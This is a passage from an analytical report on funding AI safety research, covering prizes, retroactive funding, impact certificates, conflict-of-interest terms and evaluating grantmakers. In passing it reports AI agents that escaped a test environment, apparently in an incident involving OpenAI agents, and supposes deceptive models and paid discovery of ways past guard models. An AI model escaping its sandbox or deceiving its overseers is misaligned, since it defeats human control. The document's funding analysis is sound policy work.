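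Even without fraud, quadratic funding rewards popularity. If 50 experts each give $100 to a difficult piece of interpretability research, and 1,000 viewers each give $5 to a series of videos about AI risk, each project raises $5,000 in gifts. But the formula gives the research a total of $250,000 and the videos $5 million. The videos may be worth funding, but most of the viewers have never heard of the research, so their gifts aren't a judgment of its value. Quadratic funding works best when donors use what they're paying for, as programmers use open-source software, whereas AI safety research mostly protects people who will never read it.

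### Prizes

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to choose anyone in advance. The funder announces a goal, a reward and the judges, and anyone can try. This helps people whom grantmakers don't know, and the funder pays nothing for projects that fail.

Prize competitions are expensive for the entrants who lose. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered prizes for new tests of AI risk. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the competition attracted nearly 100 entries and split $250,000 among eight winners, including three first prizes of $50,000 each. If each entry took one researcher a month, at the example group's cost of $25,000, the entrants did about $2.5 million of work and won an average of about $2,500 each. Many had probably built their tests anyway in order to publish them, which reduces their losses but also means that the prize caused less of the work.

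Supporters of prizes describe the same arithmetic as a strength. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it, so the sponsor got more than $10 of work for each dollar of prize money. Rich backers, including the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, covered much of the cost. The example group has no such backer. If donors have to pay its salaries while it competes, philanthropy still pays for the losing teams.

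Good entries can lose a prize contest through bad luck. Manifund planned to reward one essay in each of three categories in 2026 but liked 12. First-place essays won $500 in cash and a bonus prize for their category, while second-place essays won only the bonus. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* said the honourable mentions would get "glory?" Losing is a bigger risk for someone doing a year's research than for someone writing an essay in a few days.

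Several funders have tried to support applicants who don't win, and one way is to give them money from a second fund. Infobae's *Jeff Bezos destinará 4,8 millones de dólares a rescatar proyectos climáticos descartados* (2026) reports that the Bezos Earth Fund will give $100,000 each to 48 projects that entered the Earthshot Prize, an environmental award, and missed the final. A second fund can reuse the prize's search for candidates, but the money comes too late for anyone who has already run out.

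Another approach is to pay finalists while they compete. The Laude Institute, a research funder founded by a technology investor, plans to give eight teams $250,000 each for six months' work, then choose one of them for a $10 million award. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, compares this to a start-up accelerator and objects that the topics suit industry. He also points out that any funding contest can waste applicants' time. If 300 people each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, they use more research time than the fellowship funds. Paying the eight finalists doesn't compensate the applicants who were eliminated earlier.

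### A prize for inspections between AI companies

SFF is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections, in which frontier AI companies would inspect one another. The inspectors would look for security problems before a model's release, including ways the model might escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will give up to $5 million more if other donors give twice that extra amount.

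The money is tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. But it could matter to the people who would organise and supervise an inspection, and it might give a company's security staff something to show their managers. SFF also offers to check in advance whether a plan would qualify and will consider grants to support preparations, which reduces the risk of doing expensive work and winning nothing.

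The harder problem is deciding what to reward. Under a loose definition, two companies could tour each other's offices, call it an inspection and claim the prize. A strict definition, with a list of systems to examine and tests to run, would prevent that but might also exclude a better inspection that nobody at SFF had imagined. Someone has to judge whether an inspection was serious, and that person will need much of the inspectors' knowledge.

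### Paying for useful work after it's done

Retroactive funding pays for completed work that turned out to be useful, whereas a prize has a goal set in advance. Its supporters argue that it's easier to agree on what was useful than to predict what will be. If researchers expect such payments, they will also try to do work that people will value later.

The Corrigibility Research Fund combines prizes for existing work with ordinary grants on a small scale. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. By the end of September 2026 the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes, and it hoped to add more than $60,000 in December. It also gave grants worth $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Combining the two is sensible because prizes reach people who never applied, while grants help people who can't afford to work first and hope for payment later.

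Optimism, a network that makes it cheaper to use Ethereum, has tried retroactive funding on a much larger scale. In a round that ended in January 2024, it gave 30 million of its own crypto tokens, then worth around $100 million, to about 500 projects. About 145 chosen people voted, with one vote each, so large token holders couldn't outvote everyone else. A project needed support from at least 17 voters, and the median of the amounts they proposed determined its share, so one friend proposing an enormous sum made little difference.

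But voters faced more than 600 candidates, far more than a volunteer could study, so they had good reason to rely on reputation. This favored projects that were well known or good at advertising themselves. In its next round, Optimism asked voters to weight various measures of use, such as how many people used a project and how much they spent on transactions. A formula then calculated the payments. This saved voters a lot of reading, but it also gave projects a reason to inflate their numbers, and it suited only work that leaves a record of transactions.

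An AI safety fund that did the same might count citations or downloads. But a paper showing that a popular safety method doesn't work could be the most useful result of the year and still get few citations or downloads, because people stop using the method and move on. Waiting longer would give a better picture of a paper's influence, but the group that wrote it still has to pay salaries in the meantime.

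### Selling shares in a future reward

Impact certificates are meant to cover salaries before any reward arrives. A project sells investors claims on any later reward, uses their money to do the work, and passes the reward on to them if it comes.

Suppose the example group wants $50,000 for a test and thinks a retroactive funder might pay $200,000 for a good result. An investor who buys the certificate for $50,000 breaks even on average if the chance of the reward is 25%. At 30%, the certificate is worth $60,000 on average, so the investor can expect to make $10,000. At 20%, it is worth $40,000, so an investor who wants to recover the money should not buy it.

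Even a 30% chance of the reward is too low for an investor who has to wait two years for it and wants 15% a year for the risk. The certificate would have to be worth about $66,000 on average, which requires a 33% chance. Investors who care about AI safety may accept a lower return. Investors also take over part of the funder's job of choosing projects, because they lose money if they back bad ones.

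Manifund tried a small version in 2023, when Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest about AI with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants could sell shares of any winnings before the judges decided, and Manifund offered $50 for a 5% share of every good-faith entry. These sales give losing entrants some money, but only as much as investors will pay, and $50 is a small sum. Because of American securities rules, only wealthy "accredited" investors could take part at first. Manifund later let others invest if they gave any proceeds to charity.

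Certificates have a more serious flaw when a project could do harm. Suppose the example group's test has a 30% chance of earning the $200,000, but also a 20% chance of leaking an attack method that would cause $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $200,000, far more than the expected reward of $60,000. The investor would still expect to make $10,000, because investors share in the reward but can't lose more than they put in.

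A funder can try to remove this incentive by promising to pay no more than a project was worth given its risks and what people knew at the start. A lucky gamble would then earn nothing. But the funder would have to judge how the project looked before it began, much as an ordinary grantmaker does. Investors also have to trust that the funder will still exist, and still want to pay, when the work is done. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, some grantees never received the money they had been promised.

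### Promising to buy a product

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product once it meets a published standard. It suits products that a company could make but whose customers are too poor or too few to pay for them.

The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy them, with nothing going to companies that supplied no acceptable vaccine. Manufacturers agreed to supply doses for at least ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The donors added another $3.50 for roughly the first fifth of the doses, which helped pay for new factories.

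By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccines, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who cited an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. That estimate covers the vaccines' whole effect, and some children would have received them without the commitment. The economists compared them roughly with rotavirus vaccines, which reached poor countries around the same time without such a commitment. The pneumococcal vaccines spread considerably faster. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the commitment does seem to have helped with supply.

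There's much less evidence that the vaccine scheme led to new inventions. The first suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, had almost finished their vaccines by the time it began operating in 2009. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that the subsidy mostly went to two rich companies and that the price was still too high. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified about ten years after the scheme began and charged less. A guaranteed market seems to have worked well for getting factories built for a product that was nearly ready, but that doesn't mean it would produce a safety method nobody knows how to make.

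An AI version might work for something like auditing software. Donors could offer $100,000 towards each of the first 100 audits done with a tool that meets a standard, and the audited company would pay the rest. The donors would spend at most $10 million, and nothing if no tool met the standard. Setting that standard would be harder than for a vaccine, which regulators can test on people to see whether it protects them. A tool for detecting deception could find 95% of the deceptive models that engineers had built for the test and still miss a model that had learned to deceive in some other way.

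### Whether payment for results scales better

In 2026, some people preparing for the money from AI companies' share sales argued that the field should rely much more on these methods. They reasoned that a grantmaker can assess only so many projects, so ten times the money requires ten times the staff. If funders instead describe the result they want, the same announcement can offer $1 million or $100 million, and anyone in the world can respond. The funder also doesn't need to know the right people in Berkeley or London.

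This is a good argument when results are easy to check. A fund could pay $50,000 for each new way of getting past a guard model and let a computer confirm most claims. It could do the same for a mathematical proof that software can verify. A reproduction of a published experiment is a little harder to check, but another team can follow the same steps.

For most other research, paying for results shifts the work from choosing projects to judging results. Suppose a $10 million prize for better ways to detect deception attracts 500 entries, and three experts spend eight hours each on every entry. That comes to 12,000 hours, or about six years' work for one person. By Coefficient's estimate, a new grantmaker gives away $30 million in the first year, so giving away the same $10 million would take about four months. The judges could save time by rejecting nine out of ten entries after half an hour.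 They would still need about 1,450 hours, or nearly nine months of one person's work, and they might reject the best entry because it was badly written.

The post *AI safety prizes* is pessimistic about specifying a detailed technical prize for alignment, or even for a narrow part of it. As one alternative, it considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", awarded only if a varied panel of researchers agreed that the problem was solved. It acknowledges that progress will probably come in many small steps, which one big prize at the end would fund poorly. It also considers yearly prizes for the best papers, but doubts that these are a good use of expert judges' time.

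*We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* suggests a more mechanical approach without judges, in which AI companies' safety funding stays in escrow until hardware sensors and cryptographic proofs confirm that the companies are using their computers as promised. A commenter replied that donors' money for safety goes mainly to nonprofits, universities and small teams, and rarely to those companies, which pay for their own safety work out of revenue. The sensors also wouldn't measure whether the work was useful. They might prove that the example group ran its tests on the agreed machines for 400 hours, even if the tests were worthless.

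Payment for results works worst when an honest search finds nothing. If the group spends three months and $750,000 looking for deception in a new model and finds none, the developer, its customers and the government would want to know. But under a prize for finding deception, the group would earn nothing, and would have a reason to describe a doubtful case as a clear one. The funder could instead pay for any thorough search, whatever it found, but would then need somebody to decide whether the search had been thorough.

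## Writing terms that protect independence

The terms a funder agrees with researchers can matter as much as the amount of money, because research tends to favour whoever pays for it. The evidence for this is strongest in medicine, where companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades and usually have to disclose this.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The 2017 edition of its review drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 of 100 independent trials reported that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would too. Sponsored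 trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

*Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* notes that the 2012 edition put the ratio for results at 1.32, based on 48 studies. That edition also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, but by 2017 the figures on harms were too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out.

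Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of the usual quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their own data less often. A company can also test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

Some of the gap may not come from sponsors' influence, because sponsors weren't assigned to these trials at random and companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs they expect to work. The pattern also varies by field. In surgery, five of 11 studies of sponsorship found a link with positive results. Most AI safety research is more like laboratory science than a drug trial, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that much less is known about sponsorship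 in laboratory science.

Combining industry money with other funding may protect independence a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio of 2.9 makes the effect look larger than the difference of 12 percentage points does, and the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways.

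### What researchers have measured in AI

Nobody seems to have compared the results of industry-funded and independent AI studies, as Cochrane did for drug studies. The comparison would be difficult because AI papers rarely test the same product in the same way. Most studies of industry influence on AI research count researchers' ties to companies instead.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers it examined had a tie to industry, but only one in five disclosed one. When the researchers also counted editors' and reviewers' ties, they judged that only about one paper in five was likely to have stayed independent from start to finish. They checked every tie by hand. They couldn't tell whether company ties help scientists become prominent or companies seek out scientists who already are.

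AI policy has similar problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article on how to regulate AI did not disclose their company affiliations in it. The five included a Meta vice-president and co-founders of several AI companies. The article called for more evidence before governments commit to strict rules. That may be good advice, but readers would probably have wanted to know about those affiliations.

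Some measured differences between industry-funded papers and others are small. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers 2% more often than other papers do. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language processing, draws on medicine and nutrition for evidence that industry ties bias results. It also points to a stronger dependence in AI, where many academics need companies' data and computing power as well as their money.

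### Accurate answers to convenient questions

A group can publish only true findings and still mislead people by avoiding awkward questions. Suppose the example group thinks of 12 tests and can afford four. Three of the 12 would probably embarrass its funder. If the group chose at random, it would miss all three about 25% of the time. If it avoided them on purpose, it would publish four accurate reports that fully disclosed who paid, and readers couldn't tell this from bad luck. Random choice would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing the same result five years in a row, but only someone who had seen the lists of possible tests would notice the pattern.

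There are signs of this in practice. In the social media study, papers with company ties focused less on how whole platforms affect society. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found only six papers from AI companies on how AI affects people's behaviour, and none on addiction or on people forming relationships with AI. But it also found only 16 behavioural papers from universities, none of which covered those two risks, so company money can't be the whole explanation.

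The AI Risk Mitigation Fund argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that AI companies prefer work suited to their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, and neglect alignment theory. The fund finances research outside these companies and was raising money for it when it wrote this. Companies have since helped pay for a good deal of theory through the Alignment Project.

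The example group could publish its list of possible tests and its reasons for choosing four. If the list would help a company prepare, the group could leave a sealed copy with a third party and publish it afterwards. It could also let an outside critic choose one of the four tests. Both measures make it easier to spot when the group is avoiding a test, but neither helps with a test that nobody thought of or dared to write down.

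### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure takes almost no effort. It lets readers discount a finding and helps editors choose reviewers with no ties to the funder. Relying on it means assuming that readers know how much to discount and that disclosing a tie won't make people behave worse.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had taken a closer look. When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates and the volunteers didn't know, they suggested about $20. When they had to disclose the conflict, they suggested about $24. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse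 than those of volunteers who weren't warned.

The advisers may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Researchers with reputations to protect might behave better than participants in a coin-guessing experiment. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could decline a conflict of interest tended to do so when accepting it meant disclosing it. A disclosure rule may therefore help mostly by discouraging researchers from accepting money that creates a conflict.

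RAND, an American research organisation, required more from the reviewers of *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which had some authors with financial or institutional interests in the subject. It gave every reviewer the full disclosure statement beforehand and asked whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the parties with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

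The paper cites research showing that reviewers look harder when they know about authors' conflicts, but the largest trial found no such effect. A team including Loewenstein reported in 2019 that a medical journal had shown authors' disclosures to a random selection of the reviewers of nearly 1,500 manuscripts, with little effect on their ratings. RAND's specific questions might work better than a bare statement because reviewers have to answer them.

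### Recusal and the right to publish

Recusal means people with a stake in a decision take no part in it. It stops a grantmaker from voting money to a spouse's employer, but the remaining members may still know what their absent colleague would like. Recusal also works badly in a small field. If eight members of a ten-person panel have worked with the example group, the two who remain may know the least about its research.

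A right to publish without approval stops a funder from suppressing a result. In 1987 a drug company hired Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the company used that clause to get the paper withdrawn shortly before it was due to appear in 1995. The paper came out in 1997, about seven years after she had finished the study. If her contract had let her publish without consent, she could have done so in the early 1990s, but the company could still have refused to fund her next study.

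### Limits on the money

A cap on any one funder's share of income keeps a group alive if that funder leaves. With a 20% cap, the example group could accept $750,000 from a company on top of its existing $3 million, for a total income of $3.75 million. If the money replaced a grant it was losing, the limit would be $600,000. But a cap on each funder would still let four AI companies together supply 80% of the budget. The cap can also miss gifts in kind. A company that gave $600,000 in cash and $500,000 in computing would be far over the limit if the group counted both.

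Paying several years in advance removes the threat of cancellation. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports that the European AI & Society Fund's grantees ranked multi-year core funding as their greatest need. Without core funding, some could offer staff only short, insecure contracts. But a funder who pays three years in advance can do little if the work turns out badly, and a group starts worrying about renewal again in the third year. A rolling grant addresses the worry about renewal because the funder adds another year to the end of the grant each year, so the group always has at least two years' notice.

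An intermediary can collect the money from funders and choose the research itself. Paying pollution auditors centrally was part of the system that made them more honest in Gujarat. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used a similar model since 1980 to study air pollution. Roughly half of its core funding has come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from companies that make vehicles and engines. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results. In 2000 the institute reanalysed two large studies and largely confirmed their link between fine particles and early death, a finding unwelcome to the companies that helped fund it.

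The institute's funders wanted different answers, so pleasing one side meant annoying the other. An intermediary funded only by AI companies would lack that protection. It would also need to stay in operation. The AI Safety Fund's outside administrator closed, and the companies' own association took over the fund.

### Coefficient Giving's shares

Some funders try to remove the conflict of interest altogether. Under a rule Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026, its shares in AI companies go to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets. The rule also covers biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that, according to AMF, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

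The drawback is that none of the profit funds AI safety. If a $10 million investment returned $100 million, that $100 million would go to malaria prevention, when it could have funded the example group for 33 years.

The separation is also incomplete, because Coefficient already gives AMF a great deal. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced it was supplying $212 million of a $276 million grant for bed nets. If AMF later sold shares for $100 million, Coefficient could give AMF $100 million less and spend the difference on AI. Coefficient hasn't said it would do this, and it could rule this out by promising that share sales won't reduce its own gifts. It has also said it may choose other recipients in future.

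The rule also doesn't cover what Coefficient's main donors already own. Tuna and Moskovitz have no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, but Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million by November, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and to put any large return into philanthropy. They can therefore no longer profit personally from those shares, but if some of the return goes to AI safety, their grantees will still benefit when Anthropic does well.

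### Astralis's refusals

Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. More than a dozen donors in several countries support it, and none of them dominates. This policy suits the work on oversight of AI companies that Astralis is considering. It also suits the fund's support for cooperation with Asia, including China, where a fund with one government's money might struggle to look neutral.

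Astralis may be giving up a lot of funding. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for charity and could give away $37 billion a year. If Astralis could have attracted 0.1% of that annual giving, refusing it costs Astralis $37 million a year, more than a third of the $100 million it hopes to grant in 2027.

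The list, as Manifund describes it, doesn't mention investors in AI companies or the firms that supply them. A donor with $50 million in NVIDIA shares would apparently be acceptable. Astralis's partners also follow their own rules. Astralis ran its roughly $10 million call for research, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with Macroscopic, which both invests in companies and makes grants.

Other organisations have written terms that give them more discretion. The *Funding principles* of CFG, a Brussels think tank, refuse "primary funding" from governments or corporations, which could allow a company to supply 10% of its budget or perhaps 40%. Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy* rules out donations that might compromise the institute's independence, so the rule's effect depends on who decides which donations those are. The *Donation Acceptance Policy* of the Rust Foundation, which supports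 a programming language, is more specific and gives corporate sponsors no authority over the foundation's governance or operations. But the foundation's largest corporate members appoint directors under a separate arrangement.

### Friends and future employers

Rules about money don't cover friendships or career plans. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and the Foundation hired a senior member of Coefficient's staff to lead its work on preventing disease. The head of the Transformative AI Fund evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences. A researcher who annoys one of these people may have to deal with the same person when applying to another funder.

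Suppose a grantmaker who hopes to work at the OpenAI Foundation next year is deciding whether to fund a harsh test of OpenAI's models. The grantmaker owns no shares and has no job offer, so would have nothing to declare on an ordinary disclosure form. A funder could make its staff wait a year before joining an organisation that their decisions affected, but that would deter some applicants, and the field is already short of grantmakers. It could more easily ask staff to declare job talks, housemates and close friends, and have someone else decide those cases. People will define "close" differently, though, and some will define it so that they don't have to declare a friendship.

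### A contract for the example group

The example group tests a company's models, and that company offers it $1 million a year for three years, enough to pay for about three of the group's ten staff. The group wants the money but doesn't want to soften its reports, so it might start with a clause on publication.

> The group decides what to publish and when. It will show the company each report 14 days before publishing it. The company may point out errors, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but the group makes the final decision. If a flaw is still dangerous, the company may delay the report once, by up to 30 days.

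The company could delay the whole report by calling every flaw dangerous. If testing takes three weeks and the company uses all the time it is allowed, the report will appear 65 days after testing began. A company that replaces its models every two months would have replaced the tested model by then. The delay should therefore apply only to the dangerous details, and the rest of the report should be published on time. The company could also hand over confidential documents during testing and later claim that the report relies on them, so the group needs a right to refuse documents it didn't ask for.

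The clause on termination has to protect the payments.

> On signing, the company pays $3 million to an independent trustee, who gives the group $250,000 each quarter for three years. The company cannot stop or recover payments because of anything the group finds or publishes. The trustee returns unspent money only if an arbitrator decides that the group committed fraud or stopped testing AI models.

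An accusation of fraud could tie up the money for months unless payments continue while the arbitrator decides. The company can also wait until the third year, when the group will be thinking about renewal, so the contract should require the company to announce its renewal decision by the end of the second. The company could also hire the group's two best testers at twice their pay, which might hurt the group more than a missed payment. A ban on hiring them would be unfair to the staff, and courts might not enforce it. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might try to recover the gift, as FTX's did.

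Access needs its own agreement, so that a quarrel about money doesn't end the testing.

> For three years, the company will give the group every new model at least 30 days before release, whether or not it is funding the group. It will include a version with the safeguards switched off and allow at least a million queries. It will tell the group about any later changes to the model.

A company that wanted to avoid this could describe a new model as an update, answer technical questions slowly, or supply a version that keeps breaking down. The contract can define a new model as anything the company sells under a new name or promotes as more capable, but it can't make the company's engineers helpful. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites articles on Facebook's threat to New York University's Ad Observatory and on the loss of researchers' access to Twitter's data. The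 group's best defence is probably to publish a log of what it requested, what it received and when.

The disclosure clause should cover more than the grant.

> Each report will state on its first page how much the company has given the group in the past three years, in cash and computing, and what share of the group's income this was. Either side may publish this agreement. The group's staff will declare any shares in the company, paid work for it, discussions about working there, and close relationships with its employees.

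This clause would have let Epoch tell FrontierMath's contributors about OpenAI's role from the start. But a company could still send extra money through a trade association or a donor-advised fund, so the clause should also cover payments made through intermediaries. The research group can't disclose a gift whose source it doesn't know, but it could refuse anonymous gifts above $10,000. Because disclosure may make people feel freer to exaggerate, an outside reviewer should also compare the raw results with the report before publication.

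Some of these terms are much easier for the group to enforce than others. The company would have to go to court to stop the group from publishing if the contract lets it publish without permission, and would have to persuade an arbitrator to return any money the trustee already holds. But the company can cut off access to its model in an afternoon. The group would then have to sue a far richer opponent and perhaps wait a year for a ruling, by which time nobody may be using the model. The group should therefore insist on the publication clause and the trustee, and maintain enough projects that need only public access to keep its staff busy if the company cuts it off.

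## Judging whether a funding model works

A funding model works if it leads to useful work that would not have happened without it. Checking this means comparing the projects a funder paid for with similar ones it didn't. Few funders of AI safety research have tried, and most have made too few grants to learn much from one year's results.

### What could count as success

Suppose the example group's two-year, $6 million grant has just ended. The donor could ask whether any finding led someone to act differently, such as a developer fixing a flaw before release. It could also ask whether the ten staff still work on AI safety, and whether the group ever published a warning that the donor would have preferred not to see. A group may do well on one question and badly on another, since it can keep all its staff for two years and discover nothing.

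The donor also needs to know what would have happened without the grant. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, says that Manifund's regrantors were the first funders of Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, though not the largest. An early grant that lets a group start three months sooner buys three months of work. For a group the size of the example group, that work is worth about $750,000, a good return on a small grant but far less than the value of everything the group goes on to do.

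Several funders can also claim the same success. Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers, raised $135,000 in one appeal on Manifund, including $115,000 from four regrantors. If each regrantor credited their own grant with all of Apart's later graduates, together they would count every graduate four times.

The number of warnings a group publishes against its funder's interest is the hardest measure to interpret. A group that publishes none may be timid, or the AI models it tested may have been sound. A funder could find out which by paying a second team to repeat some of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings from factory chimneys.

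### Papers, citations and money

Papers are a popular measure mainly because they are easy to count. If the example group splits one result into three papers, its paper count triples without adding any knowledge. Its most useful finding might never become a paper if the group tells the developer privately and the developer fixes the problem. Citations take years to accumulate, and a safety paper can collect hundreds because people building stronger models find its method useful.

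Funders mostly report how much money they distribute. BlueDot had given $9.15 million through 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund, and SFF says it has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants since it began. One early report, *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, considered the money moved per hour of staff time. A funder could double that figure by doubling every grant, without reviewing applications any more thoroughly.

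Halcyon Futures, which helps start AI safety organisations, says those organisations have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. Follow-on funding is better evidence, since another funder looked at the projects and decided to pay for them. But it adds little information if that funder mainly trusted the first one's judgement. Lightcone Commons says that very few reliable measures separate good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to game.

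### What evaluators have found in AI safety

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) is one of the few outside checks on a safety funder. Sempere looked into 23 grants and judged that six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, three worse than hoped and three badly. He found too little information to judge the other six, so the share that did at least as well as expected could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. He also had to work out for himself what "expected" meant.

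Other follow-ups rely on what grantees report. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* prints their updates in their own words, covering many causes besides AI. Many recipients had not replied, some because the request went to their spam folders. People whose projects failed may also be slower to answer.

Missing replies can make a survey almost useless. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, surveyed graduates of its first four rounds in 2024 and heard from 72 of 158. About 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from about 35%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

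In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a study the camp's organisers commissioned from Arb Research, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate what participants would have done without the camp. They surveyed participants, traced their careers, and concluded that 5% to 10% had plausibly become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The cost was roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which is cheap if the estimate is right. But people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. If 30 of 100 participants became researchers, and so did 25 of 100 similar applicants whom the camp turned away, the camp added five researchers, whatever the participants believed.

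No comparable outside evaluation of Coefficient Giving's AI grants seems to exist. An evaluator would struggle even to list them all, because the public database omits some of the largest, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report on its grants stops at March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed.

### grantmaking.ai's 2026 round

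*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a plan to make the platform's decisions easier to study by publishing all applications, reviews and funding decisions, although applicants could keep some sensitive details private. The platform offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which large funders often consider too small to be worth evaluating. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers: the head of MATS, a co-founder of Arb Research, and a trader who had given over $1.5 million to charity.

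Reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and 33 received a share of the round's $1 million, an average of about $30,000 each. The platform published its retrospective on 14 August, 17 days after the deadline for final decisions. By then it could report application numbers and problems with the process, but nobody could yet judge the research. The grantees' first promised quarterly updates were still months away.

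The platform had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. By November it had not announced a second round, and had said only that its plans would take time. A funder may also hold off on a second round because it lacks money or staff, so this doesn't show that the first round failed.

The 58 applicants whom reviewers endorsed but the round didn't fund could be more informative than the winners. If the platform followed both groups for two years, it could compare their work. The comparison would be imperfect because the reviewers presumably funded their favourites first, and some of the 58 may have found money through Lightcone Commons, which takes in applications from grantmaking.ai. The groups are also small. If 20% of the unfunded projects produced something useful, a standard test could be expected to detect a difference only if nearly half of the funded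 ones did.

The organisers also considered preventing reviewers from seeing one another's scores, but decided against it for this round. If the reviewers agreed, outsiders can't tell whether they reached the same view independently or followed whoever wrote first.

### Longer grants with room for failure

Medical research offers better evidence, because its funders have made many thousands of grants and kept the records. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports biologists for long terms, tolerates early failures, and gives scientists time to find other money when it stops funding them. Its terms now last seven years but lasted five in the period the best-known study covers. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

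Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared HHMI and NIH funding in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 HHMI scientists and 393 similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on NIH grants, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work.

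This supports long grants, but HHMI picks scientists it expects to do exceptional work, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. HHMI scientists also get more money and prestige, either of which might explain part of the gap. A safety funder has less evidence for choosing people, since many applicants have only a year or two of work behind them. An AI model may also be obsolete long before a five-year grant to study it ends.

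### How well reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found essentially no agreement among reviewers. Scores for the same application differed about as much as scores for different ones. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were choosing among good proposals.

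Reviewers can probably tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not which of two strong ones is better. *Big names or big ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better scores produced more citations, even after allowing for the scientists' earlier records. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed some of these data in 2016 and found that scores were poor predictors of which of the best-rated grants would do well.

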